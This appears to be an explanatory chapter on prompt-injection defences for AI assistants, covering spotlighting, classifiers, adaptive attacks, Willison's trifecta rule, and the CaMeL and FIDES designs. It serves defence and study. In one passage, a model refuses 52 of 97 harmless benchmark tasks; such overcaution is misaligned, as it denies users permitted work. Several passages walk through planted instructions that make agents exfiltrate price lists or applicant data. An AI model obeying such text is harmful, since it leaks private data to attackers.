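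200 × 2 × 0.75 = 300 hours a year,

or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. That is a lot for a business with 40 staff. The shop could instead maintain only the 40 pages that answer its customers' most common questions, on returns, delivery and mattress care, which would take 60 hours. Its assistant would then have to pass every other question to a person.

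## CaMeL and FIDES: limiting what untrusted text can cause

GOV.UK Chat relies on keeping hostile text out of its index. Most companies index far more outside text than GDS does, so they also need protection in case a planted document gets in. Some defences try to stop the model from obeying the document. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, use ordinary software to limit the consequences if the model does obey.

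### Marking, training and filtering

Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique, marks retrieved text so that the model can recognise it. Microsoft describes three versions. The first puts a random marker before and after the text. The second repeats a special character throughout the text, for example between words, so that every part is marked. The third converts the text into an encoding such as base64, which the model can decode but looks nothing like the developer's instructions. In each version, the developer also tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The model may still obey it, as with role tags.

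Microsoft also offers Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks. Microsoft describes both methods as probabilistic, meaning they reduce the chance that an attack succeeds but don't eliminate it. The EchoLeak email got past a Microsoft classifier of this kind.

Model companies also train their models to resist prompt injection, and recent models do much better on standard tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, for teams of agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5.

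A model can have a low rate for reasons other than resistance. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the well-known test with attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the particular attacks in the test, citing a large contest in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

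### When the attacker adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adjust their attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed hostile texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, and used the highest-scoring texts to write the next batch. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

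Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop users from misusing a model. These were aimed at prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a classifier | Above 90% |
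| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the attack success rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The successful texts rarely looked like attacks. Many presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could finish the user's task, or as a new company policy.

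Unlike a stranger sending one email, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking the filters, saw a confidence score after each attempt. But an attacker can buy the product a company uses and practice on a private copy, much as Cato's researchers refined their attacks on Copilot. The figures are best read as what a determined attacker can achieve. They come from models that were current in 2025 or earlier.

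Combining defences helps against attackers who do not adapt. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the attack success rate was 27.3 percentage points lower with all three layers than with the best single layer. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters did not stop their adaptive attacks, though they still consider filters useful against simple attacks.

### Willison's three-part rule

A company can limit what it connects to the model instead of relying on the model's judgement. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises never giving one assistant all three parts of the trifecta behind EchoLeak: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. An attacker needs only one attack that gets through, and Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because in web security that is "very much a failing grade".

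The warning is mainly for people who connect tools themselves. When researchers find a leak in a finished product, the vendor can fix it, but nobody checks the combination of tools one employee has put together. A single tool can also supply all three ingredients, as a GitHub connector did in the attack Willison described in May 2025.

The furniture shop could follow the rule by running two assistants. One would read customers' emails but have no access to payroll or contracts. The other would read payroll and contracts from a closed corpus, which would contain no untrusted text as long as outsiders' writing was actually kept out.

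The rule addresses only data theft. An assistant that can approve refunds could still lose the shop money without reading anything private. The rule also excludes many of the jobs people most want done. For example, a buyer may want one assistant to read a supplier's email, check it against the contract and write a reply, which requires all three ingredients. CaMeL and FIDES try to make such jobs safe by controlling how the ingredients combine.

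### A rule from 1977

Both designs apply an idea from Kenneth Biba's 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation. Military computers already had rules to stop secrets from flowing to people without clearance. Biba reversed these rules to protect the reliability of information, which security engineers call its integrity. Under his version, information from a less trusted source should not flow into anything more trusted.

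In the strict version, a program may not read anything less trusted than itself. A gentler version lets the program read such material but lowers the program's own level to match:

new level = min(program's level, level of what it read)

Once a program has read a stranger's email, it counts as no more trustworthy than the stranger and can no longer change anything that requires a higher level of trust. This rule suits language models well because nobody can tell from outside which parts of the context influenced an output. FIDES is closer to this approach, while CaMeL's planner follows a stricter rule and never reads untrusted text.

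### One email request in CaMeL

Suppose the shop's buyer types, "Find the delivery date in the supplier's latest email and send it to Priya in the warehouse." An attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox and added an instruction to the email for the assistant to send the shop's price list to an outside address.

CaMeL gives the buyer's request to a planner, a language model that never sees the email. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with three steps:

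1. Fetch the supplier's latest email and store it as "email".
2. Have an isolated model find the delivery date in "email", and store the answer as "date".
3. Send "date" to Priya.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The isolated model reads the whole email, including the attacker's line, but it has no tools and can only return an answer. The planner has already written the program and does not see that answer. No step in the program sends a price list, so the attacker's instruction cannot make the system send one.

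Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this separation comes from a design he proposed in 2023, and that CaMeL's developers found a flaw in that design. If the buyer had instead asked the assistant to send the contract to the address given in the email, the isolated model would have had to extract the address, and the attacker's line could have made it return the attacker's address. The program would then have run as planned and sent the contract to the attacker.

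CaMeL's interpreter therefore keeps a record with every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the record's two main parts, which are the sources the value came from and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a Python rule checks these records and allows or denies the call. A rule for sending email might require the recipient's address to come from the user or the company's address book. An address taken from the supplier's email would fail the check, and the interpreter could ask the buyer to confirm it.

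These rules apply to one action at a time, while the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole plan before it starts, which can enforce rules about order, such as never paying a refund before someone has approved it. A plan that breaks such a rule goes back to the planner for repair.

### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL's planner must write its program without reading the email, which works for finding a date but not for a request such as "Deal with whatever the supplier is asking for". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that can handle some of these requests. Its planner works step by step, and the software hides untrusted results behind placeholder names. The planner can pass a placeholder to a tool without seeing the text, or open it and accept the consequences.

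FIDES attaches labels to each piece of data, and anything derived from several pieces gets a combined label:

| Label | What it records | Label on text derived from two others |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trusted or untrusted | Untrusted if either source is |
| Readers | Who may read the text | Only people on both lists |
| Writers | Who may have written it | Everyone on either list |

The writers label tracks influence through a text's sources, as W\* did for the documents Copilot wrote. Costa and colleagues describe this label as an option, but they used the simpler trust label in their tests.

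To deal with the supplier's request, the planner has to open the email. The context then becomes untrusted, and its list of readers shrinks to the supplier and the buyer, the two people on the email. Suppose the attacker's line now persuades the planner to fetch the price list, which the buyer, Priya and the shop's owner may read. Anything the planner writes after that has the label

{supplier, buyer} ∩ {buyer, Priya, owner} = {buyer}.

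Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use a policy that lets an assistant send data if it decided to send while its context was still trusted, or if every recipient may already read the data. An email with the price list meets neither condition, because the context is untrusted and only the buyer may read the price list. The software blocks the email, however persuasive the attacker's wording was. If the planner had opened only the supplier's email, it could still have replied to the supplier, who already knows what the email says.

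The simpler request about the delivery date also passes. Priya was not a recipient of the supplier's email, but the buyer named her in the request, so the plan already included sending her the date before the planner received anything untrusted.

FIDES can also let a small amount of untrusted information through by restricting the form it takes. For example, the planner's next step might depend only on whether the email contains a meeting request. An isolated model answers yes or no. The label records that the answer can hold only one bit, and a policy can let the planner act on it.

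Neither design prevents every leak. Suppose a plan tells the assistant to visit a supplier's website only if a contract is worth more than £10,000. Whoever runs the website learns something about the contract from the visit, even though the assistant never sent its value. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), CaMeL's developers demonstrated two indirect leaks of this general kind against their own system. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks in FIDES because a stricter rule would block too many legitimate tasks.

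### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with an ordinary assistant and with the same assistant after adding labels and rules but no way to hide text:

| System | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary assistant with labels and rules | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
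| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The rules stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as real. The average completion rate across the four groups was 84% for the ordinary assistant, 50% for FIDES, and 42% for the assistant with rules but without FIDES's placeholders. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of 6.3%, but they measured it on a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, with the rules switched off.

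Many of the failures were intentional. Several banking tasks tell the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. An assistant that can do this for a legitimate file can also do it for a planted one, and the labels can't distinguish the two.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons make the ordinary assistant look better than it is, because a careful company would not let it pay bills without a person approving each payment. They counted the tasks each system finished without any approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini. The ordinary assistant finished 24%, FIDES finished 50%, and an improved version that considers the rules when planning finished 59%. On this measure, labels save work, because a person has to review only the actions that the software cannot show to be safe. People who approve dozens of actions a day also tend to stop reading the requests,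 so fewer requests may lead to better decisions.

For CaMeL, the loss seems to shrink as models improve. On a test of industrial tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing design, reports that CaMeL let none of 629 attacks through but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code for this comparison, which may have hurt its performance.

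Both approaches can also increase token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested them on agents that operate a computer screen. The CaMeL-style design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The FIDES-style design used 29.6 times as many because its planner reprocessed the whole history at every step.

No attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test fooled GPT-5.5 without CaMeL. With CaMeL, the model completed fewer tasks, with no measured gain in security. The case for using CaMeL with this model therefore depends on attacks that the test did not include. Such attacks are a reasonable worry after *The Attacker Moves Second*, but they matter more for an assistant that can transfer money than for one that books meeting rooms.

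### How untrusted text regains trust

The guarantee holds only while untrusted text keeps its label. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL: a coordinator, one that read a database, and one that sent messages. A user asked the team to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the same data to an outsider. The coordinator placed the summary inside its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, found the instruction in it, and added a step that sent the email.

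Each agent had followed its own rules, but the label was lost when one agent's data became another agent's instructions, much as a supplier's text gets treated as internal once an employee forwards it. Chang and colleagues saw a similar failure in their email tests, where the agent that ran code trusted a request from another agent.

In the main test, with CaMeL on each agent, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on GPT-4.1, 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and never on the other three models. Peters-Gill and colleagues then had agents pass instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing text from a tool. After this change, no attack succeeded on any model, but performance on the industrial tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

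### Who decides what counts as internal?

Labels give a company more precise control than a closed corpus, whose index can only include a document or leave it out. With labels, the assistant can read the supplier's email, but the email can't cause it to send the contract. Software checks whether the data is internal before each action, so the company doesn't have to assume that everything on the shared drive is.

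But the first label has to be correct. Costa and colleagues assume that labels already exist or that software can infer them, for example from an email's sender and recipients. For their test, they marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks could use, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. Marking the fields this way was a fair way to test the rules, though it meant that no planted text carried a trusted label.

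The shop's software would probably label the buyer's shared document as trusted because an employee created it, even though it contains a pasted supplier email. Suppose the shop has 2,000 documents that contain outside text and the software labels 99% of them correctly. The assistant would then treat the other 20 as trusted. An attacker who learns that the software mislabels pasted text would target those documents, so the 99% accuracy rate is a poor measure of the risk.

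Formal proofs do not help with this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a small programming language with labels, that changing untrusted data cannot affect any value the system accepts as trusted, but the proof takes the labels as given. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned agent memories, likewise assumes that the attacker cannot change the provenance label, and acknowledges that its results depend on this assumption.

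Companies will also want ways to raise a document's trust label, since an assistant that treats most documents as untrusted is not much use. Costa and colleagues mention marking a document as trusted if it passes a prompt-injection classifier, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The warning is justified, because the guarantee would then be no stronger than the classifier, and in tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attackers beat most of the classifiers more than 90% of the time.

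A person can raise the label instead. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an email lists ten tasks, and if the user vouches for the email, the assistant can do all ten without asking again. But the user needs to see the extracted text first, as does an editor approving a document for the corpus.

### False answers

Even with perfect labels, Priya could receive the wrong delivery date. The attacker's line could make the isolated model answer "12 June" when the supplier's email gives 5 June. Neither CaMeL nor FIDES would block the message, because the answer would be a valid date and the message would go to the right person.

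*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* notes that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm, such as a planted document that leads to a misleading summary. The count of zero successful attacks on FIDES excludes it too. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with its rules on, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after reading the cases, along with others from the systems they compared. Some of the excluded cases had changed the text of an answer without changing the assistant's actions or leaking anything. Excluding them is sensible when scoring a system designed to control actions, but when an assistant only answers questions, the attacker's goal is to change the answer.

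The shop's customer service assistant and GOV.UK Chat are both of this type. They have few actions to block, so most of CaMeL's mechanisms would go unused. Keeping false documents out of the corpus gives their users protection that limits on actions cannot provide.

Labels could still help, because FIDES also attaches one to the final answer. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default, but note that a developer can apply a policy to them. The shop could tell staff when an answer draws on outside text, and refuse to show customers any answer that does. For customers, this would work like a closed corpus, enforced when the system answers. It would catch a supplier's email that had been indexed by mistake but correctly labelled as untrusted. It would not catch a false returns policy written from an editor's stolen account, because that text would be labelled as trusted.
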